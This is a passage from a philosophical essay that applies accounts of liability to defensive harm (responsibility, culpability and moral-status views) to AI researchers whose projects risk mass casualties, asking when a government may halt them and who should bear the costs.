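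The objection is even weaker in the case of an AI catastrophe. If everyone on Earth is exposed, the people at risk include babies and people who have never used a computer, and they cannot avoid the danger by staying at home. The objection is stronger when the victims are AI researchers themselves. McMahan considers a similar case, in which one driver's car goes out of control and threatens another driver. The two drivers made the same choice, but he thinks most people would say that only the one whose car is out of control is liable. If that is right, a victim's own AI research would not make her share the liability, and paying for an AI service certainly would not.

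### Whether losing a gamble makes someone liable

The fourth step of McMahan's argument relies on luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for people to be worse off through sheer bad luck, but not necessarily unjust if they are worse off because of choices they made. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *brute luck*, such as being struck by a falling meteorite, from *option luck*, such as losing money on a share you chose to buy. Otsuka and McMahan treat the driver's accident as bad option luck, because he lost a gamble that other careful drivers took and won.

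Burri accepts that the driver and the homeowner really differ, but she doesn't think luck egalitarianism explains why the difference should make the driver liable. One society might make drivers bear all the costs of accidents, while another might leave the costs of careful driving with whoever happens to suffer them. If everyone knows the rules and has equally good options, people in both societies are living with the consequences of their choices. Luck egalitarianism doesn't favour either set of rules, so we need a further reason to make the driver bear the costs.

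She concludes that the argument from choice works only if five conditions hold:

- People have equal opportunities.
- They can reasonably avoid the risky activity.
- Everyone knows that those who impose risks must bear the harm that results.
- There is an independent moral reason for having that rule.
- People differ in the risks they impose on one another.

Burri thinks these conditions do not generally hold in the real world. However, some of them fit AI researchers better than they fit motorists. Burri imagines a driver who finds walking painful and would be much worse off without her car, whereas most AI researchers could make a good living from other kinds of software. Only a few people build advanced AI and everyone is exposed to it, so the risks are not mutual. Making developers bear the costs would also reduce their incentive to take excessive risks, which is an independent reason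 to do so. Opportunities are far from equal, but AI researchers usually have more than the people they endanger.

The common knowledge condition clearly fails, and Christie argues in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* that this undermines the comparison with gambling. A casino gambler knows what counts as losing and roughly how much she could lose. The driver knows that she might hit someone, but she doesn't know whether she would then lose her right not to be harmed, and philosophers still disagree about whether she would. Christie also describes a firing squad of six riflemen, only two of whom have real bullets, and none of whom knows which two. All six do the same thing, so it seems unfair that only two should be liable. The careful researcher could similarly complain that she is liable while the 99,999 others who ran the same risk and caused no catastrophe are not.

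A murderer can be liable without having heard of liability, so knowing the moral rules cannot be a general condition of it. But Otsuka and McMahan use the comparison with gambling to explain why blameless people can be liable, and a fair gamble requires the gambler to know the stakes. A legislature could announce by statute that it will not compensate developers whose projects it halts as dangerous, so that researchers who carried on would know what they stood to lose. The rule would also apply to teams whose projects turned out to be harmless, so the statute, not liability, would have to justify their losses.

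Burri suspects that liability does not depend so heavily on how just or well informed a society is, and she takes this as a reason to prefer the culpability account.

### The racer and what her evidence required

The racer may object that she didn't choose her gamble freely. Christie (2022) makes a similar point about self-defence in *Mortal Mistakes* when criticising Quong. It is fair to make gamblers bear their losses partly because they were free not to play, but someone who refuses to ever use defensive force may suffer terribly. The racer thinks everyone would suffer terribly if she stopped. If her evidence supports this, she may have had a duty to build the system, and it seems unfair for her to lose a right by doing her duty.

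Whether her evidence supports racing depends on the risk from rivals as well as the 1 in 10 risk from her own project. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will build the system if she stops, and that the rival's version has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk if she stops is then 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, and racing is safer. If there is only a 40% chance that a rival will build it, the risk if she stops is 8%, and she should stop. Both calculations favour racing too much, because they assume that rivals pose no further danger once she has built her system.

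McMahan would probably hold the racer liable even if the calculations supported her decision. He discusses an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident, and concludes that having a good reason to drive does not remove liability. If it did, we would have to decide whether it also protected someone taking a child to the doctor or a sick dog to the vet, and he sees no principled place to draw the line. The racer's project will in fact kill a million people whom her rivals would not have killed, so it lacks objective justification however good her reasons are.

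In the 2014 article, Bazargan is more lenient towards a paramedic in the same position, because everyone is better off with an ambulance service and so has reason to accept some of its risk. Bazargan does not extend this to ordinary motorists, partly because public transport could serve the same purpose with less harm. The racer's critics could similarly say that developers should have agreed to slow down together, but this is convincing only if such an agreement was possible.

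A more general objection is that it is unfair to hold people liable when they have met all their obligations. Bazargan attributes versions of it to Ferzan and David Rodin, and replies with a case from the law of compensation. An injured walker breaks into an empty cabin to bandage his wounds and call for help. He is right to do so, but he must still pay for the broken window and the supplies, so acting permissibly does not rule out liability. The owner would not have been entitled to keep him out, because the break-in was permissible given the facts. The conscientious driver's act is not permissible given the facts, so she can be liable to defensive harm as well as to pay compensation.

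Christie doubts that we can learn much about defensive harm from rules on compensation. Those rules vary from country to country, and people can insure against having to pay, whereas it makes little sense to insure against being liable to defensive killing. This objection is weaker when the harm is the cost of a halted project, which a developer could in principle insure against.

The cabin example may still support the racer's case. Bazargan acknowledges that the community could pay for the damage, and places the cabin in a failed state to avoid this complication. A government that can halt an AI project could also compensate the people who work on it. If the racer did what her evidence required, and acted for everyone's sake, there is a good case for sharing her losses among everyone.

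### How much a barely responsible person should lose

On the simplest version of the responsibility account, anyone with the slightest responsibility for a lethal threat is liable to be killed if nothing else will stop it. Bazargan finds this draconian and proposes that a person is liable to no more than a fraction of the harm she threatens, in proportion to her responsibility for it. Suppose the Conscientious Driver is 5% responsible for a threatened death. She is then liable only to what would be proportionate for someone fully responsible for a harm one-twentieth as bad, perhaps a broken wrist. Bazargan thinks killing her could still be justified as a lesser evil, but it would infringe her rights, and her estate would be owed compensation for the harm beyond what she was liable to.

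The percentages are illustrative, but they show that the limit offers less protection as the number of victims rises. In another of Bazargan's examples, a driver carrying volatile materials takes every reasonable precaution, but an explosion threatens twenty people. If she is 5% responsible, her share equals one death, and she is liable to be killed. Five per cent of a million deaths is 50,000, far more than any loss the careful researcher could suffer from a halt. Bazargan adds up harms to different people to reach these results, but allows that there may be better ways to combine them. Bazargan also holds that nobody is liable to more harm than is necessary, so if a halt would remove the danger, the researcher is not liable to anything worse.

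McMahan's reasoning about fairness would protect her better. In later work that Bazargan discusses, McMahan says a minimally responsible person should ideally bear only a small but significant share of the burden of averting the threat, with everyone else sharing the rest. The driver bears the whole burden only because a death can't be divided. A halt would mostly cost money, which a government can divide.

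Suppose a halt costs the careful researcher $200,000 in pay and shares. On McMahan's reasoning, if her fair share is 5%, she should lose $10,000 and the public should pay her the other $190,000. Under Bazargan's limit, she is liable to lose the full $200,000, because that loss is trivial compared with the harm she threatened. McMahan's reasoning is more persuasive here, since the argument for making the driver bear all the harm assumed that it couldn't be shared. The gambler's fair share would be much larger, because she is far more responsible than the careful researcher.

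## The culpability account and honest mistakes

Under the responsibility account, the careful researcher must bear at least some of the loss from a halt. The culpability account leaves her rights intact if she is not to blame for the threat, so a government that closed her project as the lesser evil would probably owe her full compensation. How far this protects sincere researchers depends on whether someone can be to blame for a sincere mistake.

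### Ferzan's conditions

Ferzan sets out two routes to liability. On the main one, three things must be true:

1. The aggressor forms an intention to kill the defender purposefully, knowingly or recklessly.
2. The aggressor has no justification or excuse.
3. The defender must kill the aggressor to avoid being killed.

The other route does not require anyone to be in danger. The aggressor, without justification or excuse, purposefully, knowingly or recklessly behaves in a way that he is aware may make the defender believe that those three things are true. Someone who points an unloaded gun at a stranger for fun would qualify. On either route, the defender does not wrong the aggressor by using force to repel the attack he perceives.

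The names of the mental states come from criminal law, and the usual definitions are in the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on. A person kills purposefully if she aims to kill, and knowingly if she is practically certain that her act will cause death. She is reckless if she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it. She is negligent if she fails to notice such a risk but should have. A driver who sees a red light and speeds through it because he is late is reckless, and one who misses the light because he is adjusting the radio is negligent.

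Ferzan's conditions do not include negligence. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), she and the legal theorist Larry Alexander argue that negligence is not culpable, because a person who never notices a risk has not chosen to disregard it.

The careless researcher doesn't know of the larger risk that her evidence supports, so she isn't consciously disregarding it. She is at most negligent, and on Ferzan's conditions she is not liable. Others describe the account more broadly. According to Christie, Quong takes it to cover people who act negligently without an excuse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes anyone who is blameworthy "or otherwise open to moral criticism". Someone who builds a powerful system without reading its test results is surely open to moral criticism.

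Christie doubts that negligence is as bad as intending harm, but thinks it can be enough for liability. In one of his examples, Albert sees a runaway trolley heading towards five people and switches it to a side-track, where it will kill Betty. If he had looked carefully down the main track, he would have seen an obstacle that was going to stop the trolley. Christie considers him culpable because he failed to consult the available evidence before doing something so dangerous. The careless researcher failed in the same way, though Albert had a more obvious reason to look, since he knew he was about to kill someone and the researcher thought nobody would be hurt.

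### Whether reckless research is aggression

Ferzan's conditions fit a gunman more easily than a researcher. A reckless person doesn't intend anyone to die, so "an intention to kill recklessly" makes sense if it means an intention to do something that one knows carries an unjustifiable risk of killing. *Self-Defense and Culpability* (Arneson 2018) reports a similar definition from Alexander, on which a culpable aggressor intends an act that he believes will impose risks on others and that would be unjustifiable if the circumstances were as he expects. The gambler meets the first part of this definition, and whether she meets the second depends on whether her medicines are worth the risk.

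Ferzan also writes of "the defender", as if the aggressor had a particular person in mind, whereas the gambler endangers everyone without thinking of anyone. It would be strange if that made her less liable. Arneson imagines a climber who goes without a rope above a busy hiking path, although she isn't skilled enough to make a fall very unlikely. She falls towards a hiker, who can save himself only by killing her. Arneson thinks he may do so, because she was reckless about the risk to whoever was below.

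Timing is more of a problem, because a researcher, unlike a gunman about to fire, may intend to finish her system in two years, and only if the tests go well. Because Ferzan's conditions refer to forming an intention, they seem to allow defence before an attack begins, provided that waiting would be fatal. They don't cover conditional intentions. McMahan asks whether someone who intends to kill an innocent person only if certain conditions hold could be liable, and whether it matters how likely those conditions are, but he doesn't answer.

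The answer for a researcher seems to depend on her condition. If the gambler would stop only if the risk rose above 1 in 20, she already intends to take a risk of 1 in 100, and her condition doesn't help her. A colleague who will release her system only if good tests put the risk below 1 in a billion does not intend to impose a serious risk on anyone, even if the unfinished system on her computer is dangerous.

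### What each researcher believed

If reckless research can count as aggression, a sincere researcher's liability under the culpability account depends on how great she believed the risk was, whether taking a risk of that size would be justified, and whether she is to blame for her belief.

The unwitting contributor had no belief about the risk and no reason to form one, so she is not liable. The careful researcher may be liable, because even her small risk amounts to ten expected deaths. The risk is probably justified if she reasonably thinks her system will help doctors save hundreds of lives, but it is much harder to justify if the system writes advertising copy. Many researchers would never multiply so small a risk by the number of people exposed, and someone who has never done the sum is not consciously disregarding ten deaths. But a researcher who has done it needs a good enough reason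 to build the system, however careful she is.

The gambler is right about the danger, so any mistake she has made is moral. On Alexander's definition, she is culpable if the act is unjustifiable in the circumstances she expects, even if she thinks it is justified.

Arneson disagrees. He thinks a person becomes blameworthy by failing to make a conscientious effort to find out how she ought to treat others, or to act on what she finds. Someone may take advice, weigh the arguments and still arrive at false principles because she is bad at moral reasoning or had a poor upbringing. Arneson thinks it unfair to hold her responsible for what was entirely beyond her control. His example is a person who sincerely accepts utilitarianism, which he assumes for the sake of argument is false, and who kills a man because doing so produces the most good. The gambler, who weighs medicines for some people against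 deaths for others, reasons in much the same way.

So the two philosophers could give opposite verdicts on the same honest gambler. But Arneson's standard is more demanding than it looks. A gambler who has discussed the question only with colleagues who share her hopes for AI and also own shares in the company has made little effort to find out what she owes to people outside it.

The racer may believe, as in the earlier calculation, that the danger would be greater if she left the field to her rivals. She then thinks she is making everyone safer, so she is not reckless judged by her own beliefs. Under the culpability account, unlike the responsibility account, being wrong about her rivals makes her liable only if she is to blame for the mistake. She may be to blame, because a low opinion of her rivals lets her keep doing work she enjoys.

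She might also argue that the race left her no choice. Quong uses a more extreme case of pressure against the culpability account. Terrorists kidnap Albert's son and will torture and kill him unless Albert kills ten innocent officials. Quong thinks we can't blame Albert if he obeys, but that he is plainly still liable. Christie replies that Albert may well be blameworthy. People who would have done the same are in no position to blame him, but that doesn't make him blameless, and criminal law does not usually accept duress as a defence to murder. Commercial rivalry is a much weaker pressure than a threat to one's child, so if Christie is right, it gives the racer no excuse.

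But in this reply Christie suggests that culpability could mean knowingly doing what you believe is wrong. The racer and the gambler both believe their actions are permissible, so on that definition neither is culpable unless she is to blame for her belief.

### Blame for not knowing

Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) is the standard treatment of the problem. One of her examples is a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it a high concentration of oxygen. He would have known not to do this had he read a recent issue of his medical journal, but when he treats the baby, he is doing what he thinks best. If he is to blame, it seems to be because of his earlier failure to read the journal, which Smith calls the *benighting act*. Philosophers call this *tracing*, since it traces blame for an act done in ignorance back to an earlier choice.

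Courts do something similar. In 1955, Emil Decina, who knew he was prone to epileptic seizures, drove alone through Buffalo, lost consciousness and killed four children. He made no choice at the moment of the crash, but New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge him because he had known the danger when he decided to drive.

Tracing matters to self-defence only if blame for a past choice can make someone liable now. McMahan distinguishes a narrow version of the culpability account, which covers only people who culpably pose a threat, from a broader one, which covers anyone responsible for a threat through past culpable action, even if she is no longer part of it. Only the broader version could make the careless researcher liable, because she isn't culpable while she writes her code in good faith, though she may have been when she left the test results unread.

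Whether a researcher is culpable for missing evidence of danger depends on why she missed it. Suppose she saw a file named "unexpected deception results" and closed the folder because reading it might delay her launch. She knew there was a fair chance that she was building something dangerous and chose not to find out. That is reckless, so even Ferzan's stricter conditions could apply to her. If instead she was on leave when the file arrived and nobody mentioned it, there is no earlier choice to blame her for.

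The researcher who noticed the file, thought it was probably routine and forgot about it falls between these cases. In work published in the early 2000s, the philosopher Gideon Rosen argued that blaming people like her leads to a regress. She is to blame for building the system only if she is to blame for not knowing it was dangerous. She is to blame for not knowing only if she did something blameworthy earlier, such as leaving the file unread. But if she didn't realise then that leaving it was wrong, she acted from ignorance that time too, and we must ask whether she was to blame for that ignorance. The chain ends in blame only if she at some point did something she knew was wrong. Rosen concludes that we can rarely be confident that anyone who acted from ignorance is blameworthy.

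If Rosen is right, the culpability account would make very few sincere people liable, and an authority could hardly ever know which ones. Arneson's own theory has a related regress. He says people must make the effort they think appropriate, and must also make an effort to judge correctly what effort is appropriate. He supposes the regress is harmless, perhaps because he believes that the question of what we owe to others is bound to occur to anyone capable of rational action, so everyone has had a chance to take it seriously.

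This is more convincing about morality in general than about a particular file. A person can reflect on what they owe to others and never suspect that a folder on the shared drive bears on it. But at the companies building the most capable systems, the July open letter and colleagues' public resignations make the question of danger hard to avoid.

### The doubter and the colleague who never asked

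Suppose two researchers run identical projects, each of which will kill a million people. A colleague emails both a link to the same alarming results. The first researcher reads them, concludes that there is a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, says so openly and carries on. The second has hundreds of unread emails and never opens this one. Ferzan's conditions probably make the first researcher liable but not the second.

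The culpability account seems to have the uncomfortable implication that a researcher who wants to keep her rights should avoid learning about the dangers of her work, and that a manager who wants to protect his staff should keep the test results from them. It also discourages candour, since a researcher's own admission is the best evidence that she knew the risk.

The doubter has little reason to complain about being liable. Liability on the culpability account depends on what a person knows, and she knew enough to stop, so she had a fair chance to avoid it. The difficulty is that the account requires so little of her colleague.

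Tracing removes part of the difficulty. If the colleague left the email unopened because she was afraid of what it said, she is no better than the doubter, and perhaps worse. Criminal law has a similar doctrine of *wilful blindness*, which often treats people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. But tracing works only if she suspected something at some point, and an incurious person may never have done so. An investigator would also find it hard to prove why someone didn't open an email.

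Even when tracing succeeds, the researcher may be only slightly to blame. Neglecting an email is a small fault, however many people die as a result, and McMahan (2005) argues in *Self-Defense and Culpability* that slight culpability limits what may be done in response. He imagines a woman who tries to shoot a man because she thinks he is about to commit a murder. With a little more care, she would have realised that he was an actor rehearsing outdoors. Her gun is empty, but he doesn't know that. McMahan finds it less plausible that the actor would be justified in killing her than in killing a highly culpable attacker. This limit matters less for the careless researcher, who stands to lose her project rather than her life.

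A bolder reply denies that blame requires awareness. Oliver (2018), in *Liability and Culpability*, argues that people are culpable to the extent that they are not sensitive enough to moral reasons. One of his tests is whether a person would still have formed the same intention if she had cared enough about what matters. Someone who cared enough about the million people exposed to her system would probably have looked for test results before going further. On this test the incurious colleague may well be to blame, and we don't have to find the moment when she looked away. The doubter at least took the trouble to find out, but she too would probably have stopped if she had cared enough.

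Oliver's approach seems to suit this case better than Ferzan's, but it has a drawback. Arneson objects to several theories of blame because they condemn people who never had a fair opportunity to do the right thing. Some people are incurious because of their upbringing or training. If that excuses them, the regress returns, and if it doesn't, the account blames them for something they could not help, which is very close to what its defenders dislike about the responsibility account.

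### Whether blame is necessary

McMahan rejects the culpability account mainly because of the Conscientious Driver case, about which most people have weak intuitions. In his reply to an earlier paper by Ferzan, he gives a different argument, based on what a defender can know.

In Ferzan's original case, a woman loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the chambers and holds the gun to a man's head. She is culpable, and the man is justified in killing her even if the chamber turns out to be empty. McMahan changes the case so that a villain has convinced the woman that she is taking part in a psychology experiment and that the gun holds a blank. The villain has also convinced the man that she is a notorious psychopath who makes strangers play Russian roulette. The bullet is real but, as before, not in the chamber that would fire. The man cannot tell the two situations apart, yet Ferzan's account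 implies that he is justified in killing the woman only in the first. McMahan thinks the law must give him the same guidance in both.

An inspector who discovers the alarming test results is in the man's position. She can't tell whether the researcher ignored the results, misread them or never received them, and the danger is the same in each case. Christie admits that victims often can't tell whether an attacker is culpable, but argues that Quong's account has the same problem, since it can be just as hard to tell what evidence an attacker had as what he believed. He adds that on the culpability account, a defender who reasonably misjudges someone else's culpability doesn't become liable himself.

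This exchange gives a good reason not to make the power to halt a project depend on blame. But blame may still matter to who should bear the cost, which a court could decide months later after reading the emails.

Christie also questions the examples that seem to show that blameless people can be liable. The Mistaken Resident is supposed to have acted reasonably, but a man who hears that a killer is nearby would naturally lock his door. The resident instead opens it and lunges without warning at a stranger who has shown no weapon. If we think he is liable, we may be reacting to his rashness, even if the example gives him good evidence that he is in danger.

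Quong gives another case, in which someone tricks a group of soldiers into attacking civilians whom the soldiers take for terrorists. He thinks peacekeepers should stop the soldiers even if this means killing more soldiers than the number of civilians saved. Christie answers that many people think it worse to harm civilians than soldiers anyway, and that peacekeepers have a special duty to protect civilians. Where a victim may kill a blameless attacker, this might be because he has an agent-relative permission to favour his own life. A government halting a research project could not rely on that permission, because it has no life of its own to favour.

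Arneson defends a more modest role for blame. He accepts that it would be very implausible to exempt soldiers from attack merely because they were misled into fighting an unjust war. But he points out that we may kill almost any number of villains to save one victim, but at most a few innocent people to do the same, which is hard to explain if blame makes no difference. He proposes a principle called *fault forfeits first*, under which, other things being equal, when someone must suffer harm, it should fall on a person who is seriously to blame for the situation and more to blame than anyone else involved.

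Suppose two teams' systems would cause a catastrophe only if they were connected, and halting either team would prevent it. One team tested its system carefully, while the other deliberately ignored its test results. Arneson's principle implies that the government should halt the second team. If neither team were to blame, he would probably recommend tossing a coin, as he does when either a blameless attacker or a blameless victim must die. But he also holds that the numbers matter, so it doesn't follow that a careful researcher should have an even chance against a million people.

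### Whether more blame permits more harm

Quong uses cases of muggings and assaults to argue against the natural thought that, if blame makes someone liable, more blame makes her liable to more harm. Suppose that one man is about to assault you while sober and another because his friends have spiked his drink. The second man is less to blame, but Quong thinks you may use just as much force against him. He thinks the limit depends on how stringent the threatened right is, and your right against assault is the same in both cases.

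This is plausible about assaults, but the example may not show much. A spiked drink is often a weak excuse, and our sense of proportionate force is too vague for us to notice a small difference. Comparing two people is easier when a defender has to choose between them. If you could stop a joint assault by injuring either the sober man or the drugged one, it seems clear that you should injure the sober one, as Arneson's principle recommends. Quong would need to explain why blame should decide which man you injure if it does not affect what either man is liable to.

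The disagreement has little practical effect when a million lives are weighed against a halted project, since losing the project is proportionate however little the researchers are to blame. It could matter for penalties beyond what the halt requires, but those would be punishment and would need a different justification.

### Culpable people who threaten nobody

Blame might be necessary for liability but not sufficient. McMahan tests this with a case in which an attacker fires at her victim in an alley, not knowing that he has replaced her bullets with blanks. At the same time, a second attacker, acting independently, aims at the victim through a small basement window. The victim can't shoot well enough to hit the second attacker, but if he kills the first, her body will block the window.

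McMahan is inclined to think that he may do so, although he admits that intuitions are divided and that the woman poses no threat. But if she is liable while she is pulling the trigger, it is hard to see why she should stop being liable a moment later, when she throws down the gun in frustration. The same problem arises if she made her attempt yesterday, or attacked someone else a year ago. Nobody thinks that a driver who is lying to his wife on the phone is liable to be shot for an unrelated threat, but McMahan doesn't know how to draw a principled line between him and the woman in the alley.

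Arneson answers that a person must be culpable "with respect to the situation", a phrase he admits is vague. He imagines an innocent driver whose armoured vehicle is about to crush your car on a mountain road. You can either destroy the vehicle or swerve into a man on the roadside who wants you dead and is throwing snowballs at your windscreen to distract you. Arneson thinks you must swerve, even though the snowballs have no effect. Similarly, Oliver argues that a person can be liable to harm that averts a threat they didn't cause, and that culpability, properly understood, is enough to keep liability from extending too far.

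These cases matter for reckless researchers whose projects would have turned out harmless. As the culpability account is usually stated, they are not liable, because they threaten nobody. But suppose one of a hundred reckless researchers is about to cause a catastrophe, and the government can prevent it only by seizing the computers of another of them, whose own system is harmless. She took the same risk for the same reasons and was only luckier. On Arneson's view, she might be liable to lose the computers if her recklessness counts as culpability with respect to *this* catastrophe. It is hard to say whether it does. She bears no ill will towards the victims, unlike the man with the snowballs, and she has done nothing to help the other project.

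Ferzan's second route to liability might apply to her more directly. If she announces that her system has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people and keeps building it, she must be aware that others may think she is recklessly endangering their lives. Unless she has a justification or excuse, a halt they intend as defence would not wrong her, even though she was never going to hurt anyone. A researcher with an equally harmless system who kept her estimate to herself would give nobody that reason to act, and would still have a claim to compensation if the government closed her project along with the rest.

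## The moral-status account and treating others as if they lacked rights

Quong rejects the culpability account mainly because of the Mistaken Resident, whom he considers blameless but clearly liable. This will be less convincing to anyone who shares Christie's doubts about how reasonable the resident was. Quong also thinks the responsibility account makes too many people liable, including the Conscientious Driver. He proposed an account between the two in a 2012 article and developed it in his book *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020).

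### What the account requires

On Quong's account, a person is liable to defensive harm for an act when three things are true:

1. Her evidence makes the act permissible only on the assumption that someone else lacks a right that people normally have.
2. That other person does have the right.
3. The other person therefore faces a threat, or an apparent threat, to her rights.

Someone is also liable if her act threatens another person's rights and her evidence does not make it permissible at all. This condition covers the ordinary murderer, who need not be mistaken about anything.

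The resident meets all three conditions. His evidence justifies stabbing the visitor only if the visitor is a killer who has lost his right to life. The visitor is innocent, so he still has that right, and the resident threatens it with the knife.

The driver does not meet the first condition. He is permitted to drive carefully to the cinema even if every pedestrian has all the usual rights, so he keeps his right not to be killed when his car goes out of control. Quong thinks people may favour their own lives, so he still allows the pedestrian to defend herself, but he also allows the driver to fight back.

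Quong bases his account on the idea that treating people as if they lacked rights they have fails to show them the concern and respect they deserve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agrees with Otsuka and McMahan that people are liable only if they are morally responsible for a threat, but he denies that responsibility is enough. He also denies that liability is about who should fairly bear the burden of bad luck.

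The test is whether the resident's act could be permissible, on his evidence, if the visitor still had his rights. The resident's feelings towards the visitor are irrelevant. Similarly, the test for a researcher is whether her evidence would permit her project if everyone it endangers had the ordinary right not to be killed.

### Whose evidence matters

Bas van der Vossen also connects liability to evidence, but the evidence is the possible victim's. He holds that someone is liable if and only if her conduct justifies a possible victim in believing that she poses a threat of unjust harm, whether or not she does.

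Suppose a researcher runs her computers only at night because electricity is cheaper then. An inspector reasonably concludes that she is secretly training a dangerous system, when she is actually modelling rainfall. On van der Vossen's view, she may be liable to be stopped, because her conduct justifies the belief that she threatens others. On Quong's view, she isn't liable, because her own evidence gives her no reason to stop and she threatens nobody's rights, though the inspector may still be acting reasonably.

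The two views also differ about a researcher whose project is deadly but looks harmless from outside. Van der Vossen's view implies that she is not liable as long as nobody else has good evidence of the danger. On Quong's view, her liability would depend on the evidence she had.

### Why careful drivers threaten no rights

Quong holds that people have a right against a harmful act only if they can reasonably demand that others refrain from it. In one of his examples, a man turns on a light and unknowingly causes an explosion that badly burns someone else. He cannot tell harmful flips of the switch from harmless ones, so he could be sure of avoiding the explosion only by never turning on a light. Nobody can reasonably demand that of him, so he has not violated the injured person's rights.

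Driving is more obviously dangerous, and Quong justifies it by the benefits of letting people do it. He thinks that careful driving is permissible because three conditions hold:

- The risks do not fall disproportionately on some groups.
- The harm is incidental, meaning that it is a side effect.
- The risk is acceptable given the benefits that everyone gets from driving.

Even people without cars take buses, buy goods that arrive by lorry and live in an economy that depends on roads. Quong concludes that pedestrians have no right that careful drivers stay at home.

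### Whether AI development meets the same conditions

A catastrophe that would kill everyone satisfies the first condition better than driving does, since people who live beside busy roads face more danger from cars than others do. A catastrophe that killed a million people might not satisfy it. An AI system that disabled hospitals would mostly kill people who were already ill, and an engineered disease would probably do the most damage in countries with few doctors. However, a researcher who cannot predict what form the disaster would take may have no evidence that any particular group is at greater risk.

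The second condition is easier to meet. Frowe, who has criticized Quong's argument in detail, describes a risk as incidental if neither the risk nor the harm is the agent's goal or a means to it. The driver would enjoy the film just as much if there were no pedestrians on his route. Similarly, the deaths of a million people would contribute nothing to most AI projects. Weapons research is an exception if its purpose is to threaten people. A company that releases a system to find out how it fails in public may be another, because it exposes people to the system as a means of learning about the danger.

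The condition about benefits causes the most trouble. Driving has provided a century of deliveries and bus journeys, whereas much of the case for advanced AI depends on hoped-for benefits. Those benefits might reach everyone, as new vaccines could, or they might go mainly to shareholders and people in rich countries. Many people already benefit from AI, but largely from systems that pose no risk of catastrophe. If "AI development" counts as a single practice, the usefulness of software that reads X-rays helps justify building a system that could kill a million people. If building the most powerful systems is a separate practice, its supporters need to show that it benefits everyone enough by itself.

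Quong recognises that the argument from driving doesn't cover every dangerous activity. He suggests that some activities, such as keeping tigers, are *abnormally risky* and may be permissible only if society has a fair way to spread the costs, such as a tax to compensate people harmed despite the owners' care. Developing advanced AI may also be abnormally risky.

Quong also holds that whether people can reasonably demand that someone refrain from an activity depends partly on how important the activity is, how much the person would lose by stopping, whether the person had a chance to avoid facing the choice, and whether the people at risk had a chance to avoid the danger. Most of these considerations count against a frontier researcher. She could earn a good living in a safer job, she knew what field she was entering, and the rest of the world cannot avoid the danger. Her best argument is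 that the work is extremely important. If she is wrong about that, others may be able to reasonably demand that she stop.

### Each person's risk and the total

Quong's argument applies only to activities that pose an extremely low risk, so it matters whether that means the risk to each person or the total risk. In Frowe's illustration, a drive to the cinema has a 1 in 100,000 chance of threatening a pedestrian's life, and the careful researcher's project has the same chance of causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth, her project poses the same risk to each person as one car trip poses to Frowe's pedestrian.

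The total expected number of deaths is 0.00001 for the car trip and, as before, 80,000 for the researcher's project. Everyone on Earth would have to drive to the cinema, each past a different pedestrian, to match the project's total.

Frowe's number is also much too high for real driving. At that rate, someone who drove twice a day for fifty years would make 36,500 trips and have about a 30% chance of endangering somebody's life.

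The gap between individual and total risk is just as large for a smaller catastrophe. If it would kill a million people and everyone is equally likely to be among them, each person's risk is the chance of the catastrophe divided by 8,000.

| Researcher, by what her evidence supports | Each person's risk if a million would die | Expected deaths | Each person's risk if everyone would die | Expected deaths |
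|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful researcher | 1 in 800 million | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Careless researcher and gambler | 1 in 800,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| Racer | 1 in 80,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 800 million |

If only the risk to each person mattered, the gambler's project, with a million lives at stake, would be less objectionable than the drive to the cinema, because each person would face an eighth of the pedestrian's risk. Yet the gambler should expect 10,000 deaths.

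A serious argument supports judging risk per person. Rights belong to individuals, and a 1 in 800,000 risk to me is no worse for me when strangers face it too. If no one can reasonably demand, for their own sake, that the gambler stop, it is hard to see how adding more people in the same position creates a right.

But if totals never matter, someone may expose all of humanity to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death for an afternoon's entertainment, just as Frowe's driver exposes one pedestrian. Almost nobody would accept this. The driving and research cases also differ in what people would have to give up to prevent the deaths. To avoid 80,000 expected deaths from driving, eight billion people would have to give up a trip, whereas to avoid the same number from the researcher's project, one team would have to stop work and the world would lose whatever that team would have produced. Since Quong thinks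 that how much people would give up by refraining affects what others can demand of them, he has a reason to take the total into account.

Bowen and Goodrich think Quong's theory needs the Wrong Restriction, on which nobody is liable for an act unless it would wrong someone. Under that restriction, a researcher isn't liable if the total risk makes a project impermissible but gives no individual a right against it. Quong could reply that each victim has a right not to die from a project that its builders could not justify to everyone exposed to it. A person's rights would then depend partly on how many others are at risk. That sounds strange, but a whole town can sometimes demand that a factory close when a single household usually can't.

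### The five researchers

The unwitting contributor is like the man at the light switch. Nothing distinguishes her mathematical library from thousands of harmless ones, and people cannot reasonably demand that programmers stop writing such libraries, so she is not liable.

The careful researcher is not liable if her kind of work meets the conditions that justify driving. She has a good case if she is building a narrow medical tool. If she is building one of the most capable systems, her project could be impermissible even if her evidence about the danger is excellent, because the benefits do not justify 80,000 expected deaths or because no scheme exists to spread the burdens. Her mistake would then be moral, and on Quong's account a sincere moral mistake does not make an act permissible.

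The careless researcher is liable. The evidence available to her supports a 1 in 100 risk of a million deaths, and no practice with shared benefits makes such a risk ordinary. She is liable even though she sincerely thinks her system is safe and never consciously disregarded a danger. On this point the moral-status account is stricter than Ferzan's conditions.

The gambler's risk is also too high to justify in the way we justify driving, so she needs a lesser-evil justification. If good evidence shows that her medicines would save ten million people who would otherwise die, the benefits might override the rights of those she endangers. If so, she would not be liable even if the catastrophe occurred, because overriding their rights doesn't assume that they have none. If the medicines would save 15,000 people, the gain over 10,000 expected deaths is much too small to override their rights.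 Her act is then impermissible on her evidence, and she is liable.

Whether the racer is liable depends on how likely her rivals are to build the system. In the earlier calculation, her own project carries a 10% risk, and leaving the field to others carries a risk of 18% or 8%, depending on that likelihood. If her evidence supports 18%, racing makes everyone safer, so she can justify it without assuming that anyone lacks a right. On this account she is not liable, though McMahan would probably say that she is. If her evidence supports 8%, racing adds to the danger and she has no such defence.

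### Clark's objections

Clark argues in "As If" (*Free & Equal*, 2026) that the moral-status account makes too few people liable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his objections is that people can become liable through mistakes about whether their actions endanger anyone, not only through mistakes about who has which rights.

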